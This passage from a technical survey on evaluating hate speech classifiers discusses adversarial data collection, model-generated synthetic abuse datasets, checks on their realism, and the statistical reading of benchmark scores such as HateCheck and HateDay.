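A small team of writers also has habits, and a classifier can score well by learning them. Vidgen and colleagues had ten annotators in round two. At first, all ten contributed to both the training and test data, and scores were high. Scores dropped substantially when the researchers tested on entries from annotators they had kept out of the training data. They then changed the test sets so that about half of each came from such annotators.

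Their results allow a rough estimate of the effect. The development sets, which researchers use to tune a classifier, contained only entries by familiar writers. A classifier trained on round two scored 84% on that round's development set but 77% on its test set. Only half of the test set came from new writers, so the score on their entries alone may have been around 15 points lower, although tuning probably raised the development score a little.

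In rounds three and four, the same comparison gives a gap of only one to three points. The ban on templates may have helped, because a writer's favourite sentence pattern is easy to recognise. Anyone who builds such a dataset should record who wrote each entry, as Vidgen and colleagues did with anonymous IDs, because a random split puts the same people's habits in both the training and test data.

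### Closing a gap in the detection of emoji

The loop can also target a single known weakness. Users sometimes express hate partly in emoji, for instance by replacing a group's name with a picture. In *HATEMOJI*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) measured how badly classifiers handled this and then used adversarial writing to improve one of them.

Researchers read 3,295 tweets to find out how people use emoji in hate, then wrote a test suite in the style of HateCheck. Its 3,930 cases test seven abilities and include 1,804 edited versions of other cases. Perspective recognised 98% of hateful sentences when words named the group, but only 14% when an emoji did. When emoji replaced both the group and the verb or insult, it recognised none, compared with 97% when everything was in words. A newer classifier trained on all four rounds of Vidgen and colleagues' data recognised only 33% when an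 emoji named the group and 3% when emoji replaced both.

Ten trained annotators then spent three weeks writing against this newer classifier and its successors, one round per week. They produced 5,912 entries, half of them edits. These are the scores after each round of retraining:

| Training data | Accuracy on the emoji test suite | F1 on the new emoji entries | F1 on older text-only entries |
|---|---|---|---|
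| Before the emoji rounds | 78% | 49% | 85% |
| After round one | 88% | 77% | 84% |
| After round two | 87% | 76% | 84% |
| After round three | 87% | 76% | 84% |

About 2,000 entries were enough to produce all of the measurable gain, and the classifier remained almost as good at ordinary text. The share of original entries that fooled it also levelled off, starting at over 60% and falling by 24 percentage points after the first retraining but by only one point after the second.

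Better writing by the annotators could have hidden further progress in that last figure, but it can't explain the flat F1 scores, because all four classifiers were tested on the same entries. The test set had only 593 entries, though, so it could have missed a gain of two or three points.

After the first two rounds, the classifier still flagged more than half of neutral sentences such as "My new manager is [group]". These sentences are in the test suite because adding a disgusted face makes them hateful. A classifier that flags them without the face hasn't learned what the face contributes.

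The annotators changed their methods as the classifier improved. In the first round they often swapped a group's name for an emoji, and by the third they relied more on irony and mockery. Animosity rose from 4% to 14% of entries. Agreement between annotators still stayed above 0.90 on a kappa that gives values similar to alpha when labels are evenly split. This is further evidence that a larger share of subtle hate doesn't have to cause much disagreement. These annotators had studied real examples from Twitter in training, but they did not have to base each entry on something found on a hate site.

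Kirk and colleagues warn that writers can run out of ideas and start producing simple or unrealistic text. More rounds are therefore not always better, especially if the score has already levelled off.

### What this kind of text over-represents

Writers who try to fool a classifier avoid whatever it already detects. To measure this, Dinan and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages with no classifier to beat. About 18% of these free messages contained a word from a list of obscenities, compared with 1% to 3% of the adversarial messages. The word "not" appeared in 3% of the free messages and in 10% of the adversarial ones by round three. In a blind comparison of 100 messages of each kind, the adversarial ones contained more figurative language (19% against 11%) and less bullying (28% against 60%).

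Only 18% of the threats in Vidgen and colleagues' dataset fooled the classifier, and annotators wrote fewer of them each round: 376 in round two, 148 in round three and 82 in round four. A tenth of the entries went into the test set, so it probably contains about eight threats from the last round. Threats are the most important kind of abuse for moderators to catch, but eight are far too few to show whether a classifier catches them.

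A classifier retrained on such text may also do worse on authentic messages. After three rounds, Dinan and colleagues' classifier had improved greatly on adversarial messages, but its F1 on Wikipedia comments had fallen from 83% to 78%. It caught slightly more of the offensive comments, but its precision dropped from 85% to 71%. Training on the freely written messages instead lowered F1 only to 82%, so most of the loss came from the adversarial writing rather than from adding invented text.

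Results from other datasets are less discouraging, but they don't show a clear benefit on real posts. According to *PersonaHate*, a classifier trained on Vidgen and colleagues' four rounds had an F1 of 72% on posts from Twitter and Gab and 67% on comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. A similar classifier trained on 13 existing hate speech datasets scored 72% and 69%, though those datasets may have included some of the test posts.

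Adversarial text is also a poor test for comparing classifiers. If a test contains only texts that fooled one classifier, that classifier scores zero by design, as Dinan and colleagues note about their own results. Another classifier could score 30% without being any better on other text. Vidgen and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping entries that did not fool the classifier, which make up almost two thirds of their dataset.

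Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the problem using reading and reasoning questions. They removed the questions that were easy for one model and tested 18 models on the rest. Scores generally fell, and they fell most for models built on the same base as the filtering model. The ranking of the models depended on which model had filtered the questions. Annotators also disagreed on unusually many of the remaining questions.

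Phang and colleagues found signs of the same unfairness in two datasets where people wrote new questions against a model instead of filtering existing ones, but they considered two datasets too few for strong conclusions. They also cite *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021) as evidence that training on adversarial questions improves performance on other adversarial questions but worsens it on data from other sources.

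Hate speech written against one classifier seems to be hard for others too. In *Hatevolution* (2025), three language models had a macro-F1 of 52% or 53% on a set of adversarial hate speech, compared with 61% to 71% on HateCheck. The models' rankings were positively correlated across four hate speech benchmarks, including these two.

The 2021 paper on *Dynabench*, the online platform that Vidgen's, Kirk's and Goldzycher's teams all used, recommends training on a mix of adversarial and ordinary data and testing on both. This is sensible because an improvement on adversarial text alone may mean only that the developers have fixed the mistakes their writers happened to find.

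### Giving writers help

Writers run out of ideas, so Goldzycher and colleagues varied the help they gave from round to round. In the first round, people wrote freely, and 41% of their examples fooled the classifier. In the second, they checked German translations of Vidgen and colleagues' entries that had fooled the classifier, and could write new examples based on them. The fourth round consisted mainly of label-flipping edits.

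The third round used authentic text. The researchers ran their classifier on a million sentences from German newspapers, assuming that newspapers print very little hate speech, and it flagged 8,056 of them. Annotators checked 3,227 of the flagged sentences and marked only 87 as hateful, and an expert rejected 40 of those labels. This is an easy way to find realistic false alarms, but it can't find hate that the classifier misses, and journalists don't write like people on social media.

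Mixing the methods worked much better than using any one alone. Adding 800 examples from one round to the training data changed accuracy on the German version of HateCheck by between −2 and +3 percentage points, while adding 800 from all four rounds raised it by 10. Scores on the original web datasets fell slightly with the added data, much as they had for Dinan and colleagues.

More recently, language models have done some of the writing. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a safety benchmark for Singapore that covers hate, insults, threats and other harmful content. One language model wrote messages in Singlish, and another checked the output of five moderation classifiers for mistakes, including false alarms. A human reviewer discarded messages that made no sense or did not fit local usage. This process produced 293 of the 1,341 Singlish examples. The rest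 came from local web forums, some of them reworded.

Using five classifiers makes the text less dependent on the quirks of any one. But the team only searched for weaknesses and did not retrain the classifiers and repeat the process. Three language models also supplied the final labels by majority vote. Each agreed fairly well with human annotators (kappa was between 0.68 and 0.72), but wrong labels are more common among texts selected for seeming to fool a classifier. A person needs to check the label of each of those 293 examples, as well as whether the Singlish sounds right.

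## Generating text with language models and checking its realism

In an afternoon, a language model can cheaply write thousands of messages about any group a team chooses. *PersonaHate* generated 791,000 texts for about $120 in fees, plus some 40 hours of computing for self-hosted models. Models are therefore well suited to filling gaps in coverage. It is harder to tell whether their messages resemble what people really post, and the resemblance varies a lot from model to model.

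### Replacing HateCheck's templates

HateCheck's templates had to suit all seven groups, so they leave out claims specific to one group, such as that immigrants are criminals. In *GPT-HATECHECK*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) used a language model to write more specific and varied cases.

The 5,874 generated texts cover 24 of HateCheck's 29 tests, leaving out the five on odd spelling. For each test and group, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 received a description of the test, sometimes with an example, and wrote about 40 messages.

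Models don't always follow instructions, so the researchers used a second model, trained for natural language inference, to check whether each text fit its test. They did this by checking statements that should be true of a fitting text. For harmless negations, such as "No [group] deserves to die", the model first had to classify the text as containing a negation. A program then deleted the negating words, and the model had to classify the remaining text as hate speech. The check removed about a fifth of the texts and left 4,731.

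GPT-3.5 had the most trouble with negation, neutral statements about a group, hate that only becomes clear in a later clause or sentence, and innocent words that look like slurs. Some faulty texts passed the check. One text in the finished set, meant to contain an innocent word that looks like a slur, reads "I hope you have a transparent and fulfilling day!" Another, for the test on reclaimed slurs, contains no slur. A third was meant to insult a group such as a profession, but it attacks heterosexuals and is still labeled "non-hateful".

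People then rated the 951 generated texts that were about trans people or about no group. Crowdworkers agreed with the intended label on 92.7% of the texts that passed the check and 91.5% of all the texts, so the check hardly improved the labels. It did more to keep texts on topic, as a PhD student judged that 88.6% of the texts that passed fitted their test, compared with 83.3% of all the texts. Crowdworkers answered the same question, but how often they agreed with each other was close to chance (Fleiss' kappa 0.05).

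If 7% of the labels are wrong across the whole dataset, about 350 texts are mislabeled. The best current models misclassify only about 2% of HateCheck, so most of their apparent errors on this newer set could be labeling errors.

The new texts are clearly more varied than HateCheck's. For example, they share fewer four-word phrases with each other, with an overlap score of 0.59 compared with 0.76. Jin and colleagues also call them more natural, because GPT-2, an older language model, could predict their wording more easily. This is weak evidence that they resemble real posts, which are full of slang and typing errors. Language models tend to produce predictable wording, so one model's text will usually be easy for another to predict. The comparison also didn't include any real posts.

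To see whether the new cases reveal new weaknesses, the researchers tested HateBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on abusive text. It was less accurate on the new texts in ten of the 13 tests of hateful content. Its accuracy was around 30 percentage points lower in the tests for negated praise, hate phrased as a question, and hate that refers back to a group named in an earlier clause. HateBERT had scored over 90% on most of HateCheck's simplest tests, such as open expressions of hatred, but it missed many of the new texts, which were hateful without using slurs or swear words.

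On harmless texts the pattern was reversed, and HateBERT usually did better on the new ones. It scored the new texts lower, averaging 0.77 for hateful and 0.36 for harmless ones, compared with 0.91 and 0.63 on HateCheck. The gap between the two averages was larger on the new set, so some of the newly found weakness may only mean that the cut-off was too high for politely worded hate.

An earlier collection, *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2022), was meant to help with this kind of implicit hate. GPT-3 wrote hateful and harmless statements about 13 minority groups, and for some statements a classifier steered GPT-3 towards wording that the classifier would mislabel. According to Jin and colleagues, human readers found the statements hard to tell from human writing. But in Jin and colleagues' tests, a version of HateBERT trained on ToxiGen labelled most of the new texts, which a different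 model had written, as non-hateful. Its macro-F1 was 33%, compared with 70% for the ordinary version.

### Covering 34 groups

*PersonaHate* has much broader coverage. It used eight language models to write short positive and negative texts about each of 34 groups, from the viewpoints of 2,285 imaginary speakers. It labelled a text hateful if at least four of six automatic judges voted that it was.

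Only 13.9% of the texts counted as hateful, even though half of the requests were for negative views. The share ranged from 3.6% to 18.7% depending on the model, and from 3.5% for texts about atheists to 27% for texts about Jews. These figures reflect how the models wrote and how the judges rated the texts. They don't measure how often real people attack each group. For training, the researchers selected 67,452 texts, half of them hateful, with nearly equal numbers for each group.

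Variety was measured by converting each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two vectors is 0 if they point in the same direction and grows as the meanings diverge. When one model wrote as different speakers rather than with no particular speaker in mind, the average distance between its texts rose from 0.42 to 0.58. The texts were also more varied than those in HateBenchSet, an earlier model-written collection, for 32 of the 34 groups.

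However, variety does not guarantee quality. The most varied texts in HateBenchSet, with a distance of 0.76, came from the model OPT, and the same paper reports that OPT's output contains incomplete sentences and leftover pieces of instructions. Random sentences would probably have an even higher distance.

Covering more groups also seems to make training data better, but it is hard to say by how much because the amount of data grew too. A classifier trained on 20,000 texts about ten groups had an average F1 of 74.3%, one trained on 34,000 texts about 17 groups had 75.6%, and one trained on 67,000 texts about all 34 groups had 77.6%. The paper also reports a gain of 10.2 points from group coverage, but this matches a comparison of 2,000 texts about one group with 10,000 texts about 34, where the amount of data also differs.

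Comparisons with equal amounts of data show a smaller benefit. With 10,000 texts from one model, going from five groups to 34 raised F1 from 72.4% to 74.7%. With 2,000 texts from eight models, going from one group to 34 raised it from 70.8% to 72.6%. Using eight models instead of one helped more, by four to six points. (These figures come from the paper's tables. Its main text gives different ones, which put the benefit of group coverage anywhere from 0.4 to 6.7 points.)

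The researchers tested their classifiers on four benchmarks. Three consist of real posts, mostly from Twitter, Gab, YouTube and Reddit. The fourth is HateBenchSet, which language models wrote about the same 34 groups. Averaging all four hides a large difference, so the table separates them:

| Classifier | Training data | F1 on model-written texts | Average F1 on the three sets of real posts |
|---|---|---|---|
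| RoBERTa | PersonaHate | 87.1% | 70.4% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | PersonaHate | 88.9% | 73.7% |
| RoBERTa | Vidgen and colleagues' four rounds | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| RoBERTa | the four rounds, then PersonaHate | 87.8% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none for this task | 78.3% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PersonaHate | 85.8% | 75.9% |

The classifier already trained on Vidgen and colleagues' human-written entries improved only on the model-written benchmark, and its average on real posts did not change. A RoBERTa classifier trained only on PersonaHate did worse on real posts than the one trained on the human-written entries. Llama improved by almost eight points on real posts, but it had no previous training for this task, so part of its gain may come from learning where to draw the line between hateful and harmless text.

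Generated text is probably most useful when no other data exists yet. Researchers used only 540 new texts about recent topics, such as hate related to vaccines and masks, to raise Llama's F1 on a benchmark of such topics from 61% to 77%.

### How to check realism

There are three main ways to check whether generated abuse is realistic:

1. Ask people who know the setting to judge the texts, mixed with real ones and without saying which are which.
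2. Compare the datasets as a whole, including the length of messages, the vocabulary, the share of toxic messages and the mix of types of abuse.
3. Train a classifier on one source and test it on the other, in both directions.

All of them need some authentic text for comparison, and a team that generates abuse often does so because it has none.

Human judgments of realism need authentic posts for comparison, because readers doubt some real posts too. In a blind test for *PersonaHate*, readers thought that a person had written 59% of the generated texts and 77.5% of the real posts. Overall, they identified the source correctly 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

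People can also judge whole conversations. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants saw a real Reddit conversation next to one of the same length and structure written by GPT-4o or Llama 3. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* that model-written conversations can pass such tests, but they argue that this is a low standard because people overlook subtle differences.

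One study had nine open models reply to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users, then trained BERT to distinguish these replies from real ones. Its accuracy was at least 85% for every model on every platform. Attempts to make the replies more human lowered this to between 70% and 80%. Toxicity was among the most useful signals for detecting replies from nearly all the models. Some of the models that were hardest to detect still differed from people in many of the topics and emotions they expressed, so evading a detector doesn't prove that text is realistic.

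Most of these models were small, and none was as capable as the best current ones. But text from the largest, with 70 billion parameters, was no more convincing than text from the others, so greater size alone may not solve the problem.

### Plausible messages in an unrealistic dataset

Checking messages one at a time doesn't show what a dataset is missing. Every message could be a believable insult while the dataset contains no threats, typing errors or small talk.

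Differences in frequency are just as hard to notice. Suppose 19% of real messages are toxic, but 40% of a model's messages are. Someone who sees a single message and has only its toxicity to go on can guess the source correctly about 60% of the time, by assuming that toxic messages come from the model. With 100 messages from the same source, the expected number of toxic ones is 19 or 40, and the guess would be right almost 99% of the time. (This assumes that the messages are independent, which messages from one conversation are not.)

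Research on ordinary social media posts has found differences of this kind. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) describes generated posts that are plausible individually but share patterns that distinguish them from real ones. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), models without special training wrote tweets that were too long and repetitive and had too many hashtags. Further training on human-written text made the tweets more like real ones.

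Such patterns are most damaging when a team adds generated abuse to real harmless posts. If nearly all the abusive messages are long and tidy and the harmless ones are not, a classifier can score well by recognising a language model's style. Generating the harmless messages the same way prevents this, although the classifier may still learn other patterns in the model's output.

### Softened and exaggerated bullying

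*SynBullying* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison for abuse. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Grok 2 each wrote 40 group chats in which teenagers bully a classmate. Each chat has 11 characters: a victim, two bullies, and four supporters on each side.

The researchers compared these chats with a dataset they call authentic, but it is an English translation of the ten chats that Italian pupils acted out for Sprugnoli and colleagues. The study therefore compares two kinds of synthetic text. It can show how the models' chats differ from role-play by 12-year-olds, but not from real bullying. BullyBench's raters also found the translated role-plays less realistic than real Instagram threads.

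The models used the same four scenarios as the pupils. The main results were:

| Measure | Role-play | GPT-4o | Llama | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic messages | 19.2% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 39.8% |
| Swear words per 100 words | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 1.36 |
| Messages with a neutral tone | 44.8% | 33.9% | 17.6% | 14.9% |
| Average words per message | 8.3 | 9.3 | 15.8 | 16.5 |
| Average messages per chat | 219 | 119 | 83 | 99 |
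| Messages from bullies | 28.7% | 18.2% | 26.2% | 27.8% |
| Messages from the victim's supporters | 28.7% | 43.4% | 31.1% | 32.3% |

GPT-4o wrote milder bullying than the pupils did. It used almost no swear words, although the researchers had asked for strong language, and it gave much more space to the victim's supporters. Grok wrote twice as many toxic messages as the pupils did. Some of this difference may come from the instructions, since the pupils had to avoid swearing too much.

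Llama was closest to the pupils in toxicity, and Kazemi and colleagues also rank it closest in language. The language ranking is debatable because Llama's messages were nearly twice as long as the pupils', while GPT-4o's were only slightly longer. Llama and Grok also wrote far fewer neutral messages, so their chats are of limited use for testing whether a classifier wrongly flags remarks like "ok" and "what time".

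Each role's share of messages is the least informative figure. The pupils' games had a similar cast, so a model could roughly match the pupils' shares by having every character speak about equally often.

### Measuring the difference between two mixes

A single number can summarise how far apart two datasets are in their mix of messages. Kazemi and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P be the share of each type of message in one dataset and Q its share in the other. The calculation first averages the two mixes to get M, then measures how far each one is from this average:

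M = (P + Q) / 2

divergence = ½ × sum of P × ln(P / M) + ½ × sum of Q × ln(Q / M)

Each sum runs over all the types. The result is 0 if the mixes are identical and about 0.69 if they have no types in common.

For example, 36.4% of the role-play messages were harmful, compared with 53.6% of Grok's. The average is 45.0% harmful and 55.0% harmless. The two sums and the divergence are all about 0.015. This looks tiny next to the maximum of 0.69, although a difference of 17 percentage points is large in practice. The divergence is therefore best for ranking several datasets against the same reference, while the percentages are easier to interpret.

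By this measure, GPT-4o and Llama matched the role-play almost perfectly, with divergences of 0.0002 and 0.0003. GPT-4o's result is surprising because its share of toxic messages was only a tenth of the pupils'. The two measures differ because a separate classifier, which probably responds mostly to rude words, counted the toxic messages, while GPT-4o itself decided which messages were harmful. By its own standard, GPT-4o wrote about as much harmful content as the pupils, but in much politer language.

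The 36.4% figure for the role-play also seems to come from GPT-4o's labels, since it matches the share of role-play messages that GPT-4o labelled harmful (797 of 2,192). Human annotators labelled only 664 harmful, or 30.3%. Using the same model to label all the chats makes the comparison fairer, but GPT-4o also generated some of the chats it labelled.

For the types of harm, the divergence was 0.03 for GPT-4o, 0.07 for Grok and 0.08 for Llama. Grok and Llama wrote more insults based on prejudice than the pupils did. Real bullying can include the racist and religious abuse that the pupils never wrote, so a dataset that diverges more from the role-play could still be more realistic.

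*Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison with the translated role-play to apologies, humour and how the conflict escalates. The models reproduced the broad structure, such as who takes part and the bullies' power over the victim. They did worse on how strongly each role behaves and how this changes over time. GPT-4o again suppressed harm and Grok amplified it, while Llama was the most balanced but blurred the differences between roles.

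These models are well behind the current ones. But they came out within months of each other and erred in opposite directions, so a team can't assume its own model errs the same way as somebody else's.

### Training on one source and testing on the other

Transfer tests show whether differences like these matter to a classifier. Kazemi and colleagues trained BERT on one kind of chat and measured its F1 for harmful messages on another. When they tested it on the role-play, they always used chats that it had not seen in training. For comparison, the last column gives the score for flagging every message, based on the human labels for the role-play and GPT-4o's labels for the rest:

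| Training chats | Test chats | F1 | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Role-play | 68.2% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | Role-play | 49.0% | 46% |
| Grok | Role-play | 50.5% | 46% |
| Llama | Role-play | 53.4% | 46% |
| Role-play | GPT-4o | 37.9% | 51% |
| Role-play | Llama | 61.7% | 56% |
| Role-play | Grok | 75.7% | 70% |
| Role-play and GPT-4o | Role-play | 65.8% | 46% |
| Role-play and Grok | Role-play | 67.7% | 46% |
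| Role-play and Llama | Role-play | 68.7% | 46% |

Classifiers trained only on generated chats did poorly on the role-play, even though they had more training messages. The one trained on GPT-4o's chats scored barely higher than flagging everything would. Adding generated chats to the role-play training data changed the score by between −2.4 and +0.5 points, so it helped very little at best.

Part of the loss comes from the labels. GPT-4o labelled all the generated chats, and when it labelled the role-play, its F1 against the human labels was only 75%. A classifier that copied GPT-4o's judgment perfectly would therefore still disagree with some of the human labels. Classifiers trained on the role-play also had an advantage when tested on it, because the training and test data shared the same scenarios and probably some of the same pupils.

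A high classifier score doesn't necessarily mean that generated text is realistic. The classifier trained on the role-play scored better on Grok's chats than on the role-play itself, but exaggerated abuse is easier to detect, and more of Grok's messages were harmful, which raises F1 on its own.

The low score on GPT-4o's chats is also ambiguous. Kazemi and colleagues see it as evidence of a blind spot for politely worded bullying. That would be a serious weakness if teenagers bully each other this way, but it matters much less if such bullying appears only in GPT-4o's chats. The transfer test can't settle this, but comparing GPT-4o's messages with real examples of polite bullying could.

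According to the 2026 paper by Kazemi and colleagues, an earlier study from the same group, *Synthetic vs. Gold* (2025), found that classifiers trained on synthetic bullying performed almost as well as those trained on authentic data. This is hard to reconcile with SynBullying, where the best classifier trained only on generated chats was 15 points behind.

Hui, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *ToxiCraft*, used GPT-4 to produce variations on a small number of labelled tweets, then trained BERT on the result. When GPT-4 started from 200 real tweets, BERT matched or beat its performance with the full human-labelled data on three of four datasets. On general hate speech, for example, macro-F1 was 89%, compared with 86% for the human-labelled data. With only 50 real tweets, it was 62%. Political abuse was the hardest to generate, and BERT did worse only on the fourth dataset, which covered hate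 in the 2020 US election (70% compared with 74%).

Real starting examples probably give the generated texts some of the language and types of abuse in the test data. They can also pass on a collection's quirks, such as an excess of tweets about football. Quirks don't seem to explain all of the improvement, because text generated from one dataset also improved results on another, from 55% to 67%. However, Hui and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have seen the older tweets in its own training. Some of their lowest scores are also odd. On one dataset, starting from 50 tweets gave a macro-F1 of 15%, less than BERT would get by giving every tweet the same label.

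### Unrealistic text can still help in training

Training data doesn't have to be realistic to be useful. In *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula and Tonelli (2024) started with 1,000 real posts and generated more in 16 ways, using four small models, each with or without extra training on the real posts and with or without naming a target group. They then trained classifiers on the real and generated posts together.

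Two annotators with experience in hate speech research read 70 texts from each of the 16 sets and judged whether a person could plausibly have written them. The share judged realistic ranged from 0% to 86% across the sets. Naming a target group usually made the texts more realistic, but the texts were often not about that group. Even in the best set, only 66% were.

The realism ratings did not predict which data would be most useful. A nonsensical set, with no realistic texts, gave the highest macro-F1 of the 16 (79.8%), while the set rated 86% realistic gave 77.4%, about the same as using no generated text (77.3%). Across all 16 sets, the correlation between realism and macro-F1 was close to zero (about −0.16). The comparison isn't entirely fair to the most realistic set, because only about 300 of its hateful texts passed an automatic label check, compared with 15,000 in the nonsensical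 set.

Replacing words in the real posts with synonyms, or inserting, swapping and deleting words at random, took much less compute and did slightly better than all 16, with a macro-F1 of 79.9%. Few people would post the resulting sentences, but training on them may keep a classifier from depending on exact wording. Combining these sentences with texts from one of the models raised the score to 80.5%.

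These results apply only to training data, whose benefit Casula and Tonelli could measure on real posts. If they had put the nonsensical texts in the test set instead, the score would have measured how well a classifier handles such texts.

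## Reading the scores and judging what they say about real use

A score on synthetic text measures how well a classifier handles that text. Mistakes on clear cases often indicate problems that also occur in real use, but the percentages are rarely the same there.

### What failing and passing show

A functional test checks a general claim, such as that a classifier can recognise threats. A few clear mistakes can refute the claim, but no number of correct answers can prove it, because the classifier may still fail on a threat that nobody thought to write. Röttger and colleagues call this "negative predictive power" and would consider it misuse to claim more from a good HateCheck result.

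Perspective, for example, caught all 133 direct threats in HateCheck, but these are probably 19 sentences, each repeated for seven groups. A classifier that misses one threat in ten would still catch all 19 about one time in seven, so Perspective could have a fairly serious weakness despite its perfect score.

A high overall score can also hide a weakness that the test did find. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* reports results from September 2026 for four current language models, all with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hateful cases and the accuracy on harmless ones) above 95% on HateCheck. For each group, the researchers compared the error rate with the average for the other six groups on the same sentences. Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same hate against others, and DeepSeek Flash missed it 4.4 points more often.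 When a sentence expressed disgust at "women like you", the models often described it as being about one person, but they treated the same sentence about trans people as an attack on the group.

A failure shows a weakness only if the gold label suits the classifier's purpose. All four models misclassified the same 26 HateCheck cases, whereas independent mistakes would have overlapped on about three. In 24 of the 26, the text abused an individual or an unprotected group, so flagging it as hateful was a mistake only under HateCheck's narrow definition.

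Some labels are doubtful. For *Lost in Moderation*, an audit of five commercial services, two researchers reread about 2,000 of the services' apparent mistakes. Depending on the service, they judged that 7% to 12% of the "missed" texts were not hateful and that 2% to 13% of the "false alarms" were hateful. They were unsure about another 9% to 18%.

Finally, a failed test doesn't show how often the weakness matters in real use. When Tonneau and colleagues looked at non-hateful tweets that classifiers had ranked as very hateful, they found many that mentioned hate speech without endorsing it, so the problem with quoted hate that HateCheck tests for also occurs in real posts. However, tweets that were offensive but not hateful were a larger problem, making up about a third of the 50 highest-ranked tweets in each sample.

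### How 77% accuracy can mean 2% precision

In 2020, Perspective correctly labelled 89.5% of HateCheck's hateful cases and 48.2% of its harmless ones. Because 68.8% of the cases are hateful, its overall accuracy was fairly high:

0.688 × 89.5% + 0.312 × 48.2% = 76.6%

Suppose Perspective had the same two rates on 10,000 posts, of which 1% are hateful. It would catch about 90 of the 100 hateful posts and wrongly flag about 5,130 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its accuracy would fall to 49%, and only 1.7% of the flagged posts would be hateful.

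This is not a forecast either. The HateCheck team chose harmless cases that classifiers were likely to get wrong, such as "No [group] deserves to die". Most real harmless posts are about lunch or the weather, and a classifier should make far fewer mistakes on them. Precision depends heavily on how many fewer:

| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | Share of flagged posts that are hateful |
|---|---|
| 52% (the rate on HateCheck) | 1.7% |
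| 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

All four rows assume that 1% of posts are hateful and that the classifier catches 89.5% of them. HateCheck can't show which row is closest to the truth, because it contains no random sample of ordinary posts.

By the same calculation, even a much better classifier that labels 98% of both abusive and non-abusive text correctly would have a precision of only 33% at 1% prevalence. It may do far better in practice, but a synthetic test can't confirm that.

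The 89.5% isn't a reliable estimate for real hate either, since HateCheck gives most forms of hate about equal weight. The figure may be much lower on a platform where most hate is implied.

### How much a score could vary by chance

Take a HateCheck test of 140 cases, which are 20 sentences repeated for seven groups. If a classifier gets a share p of n cases right, the usual 95% margin of error is

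margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 85% accuracy on 140 cases, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. This assumes that the cases are independent. If the classifier always gets all seven versions of a sentence right or all seven wrong, there are only 20 independent cases, and the margin is about 16 points.

The formula is rough for small samples and would put the upper limit at 101%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives a range of 64% to 95%. A classifier that scores 75% on such a test may therefore be just as good as one that scores 85%.

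The true margin is usually somewhere between these extremes. If r is the correlation between mistakes on different versions of the same sentence, the 140 cases are worth about

140 / (1 + 6r)

independent ones. With r = 0.5, for example, they are worth 35, and the margin is about 12 points.

It is hard to guess r in advance. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, swapping the target group changed the verdict on only 0.9% to 10.5% of the hateful sentences, depending on the model. A model that gets nearly everything right will mostly give the same verdict across versions whether or not its mistakes are correlated, so these low rates don't prove that they are. Hy4's mistakes were poorly correlated, since when it missed a sentence about women, it usually caught the same sentence about another group.

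The bootstrap method avoids the guess. A program draws 20 sentences at random from the 20 in the test, allowing repeats, and keeps all seven versions of each. It calculates the accuracy on that sample, repeats the draw and calculation a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the accuracies. With only 20 sentences, this range is still approximate.

Such an interval indicates how much the score might have changed if the same people had written other sentences of the same kind. It doesn't cover the difference between the test and real use, where some hate takes forms that those people would never have thought of writing.

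Comparing groups also requires using the same sentences for each. GLM-5.3-Flash, another of the four models, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless cases about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. However, eight of the 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On sentences shared by all seven groups, the difference shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

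### Testing on a representative day of Twitter

For HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues measured how well classifiers find hate in ordinary posts. They randomly sampled 20,000 tweets from one day for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. They tested Perspective, two small general-purpose language models and various freely available hate speech classifiers on these tweets, existing hate speech datasets and HateCheck.

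Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the existing datasets and only 9.4% on the random tweets. The best classifier did not reach 50% on both precision and recall at any cut-off in any language or country.

The drop from 87% to 9% exaggerates the difference, though, because average precision depends on how common hate speech is in the data. Ranking texts at random scores about 69% on the English HateCheck and 0.7% on the random tweets, so the classifiers were about 13 times better than chance on Twitter. An average precision of 9% is still too low for automatic removal, because roughly ten in eleven flagged tweets would be false alarms, averaged over the possible cut-offs.

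Differing definitions also explain part of the gap. HateDay counts attacks on political groups as hate, while HateCheck labels "Death to all capitalists" non-hateful. A classifier that follows HateCheck's definition perfectly would therefore miss much of the hate in HateDay. Political hate was over-represented among the actual misses in 10 of the 12 samples.

Comparing classifiers with each other is fairer, because all of them faced the same tweets and definition. These are the average precision scores for English:

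| Classifier | HateCheck | Random English tweets | Random US tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on Vidgen and colleagues' four rounds | 98.7% | 4.2% (± 2.2) | 3.1% (± 0.9) |
| Perspective | 95.1% | 10.1% (± 3.5) | 12.3% (± 3.4) |
| BERTweet hate speech classifier | 82.2% | 9.0% (± 3.9) | 8.2% (± 2.7) |
| DehateBERT | 75.0% | 7.2% (± 4.4) | 4.6% (± 2.3) |
| BERT, trained on HateXplain | 74.3% | 2.5% (± 1.0) | 4.6% (± 2.3) |
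| IMSyPP | 65.9% | 0.6% (± 0.2) | 0.6% (± 0.2) |

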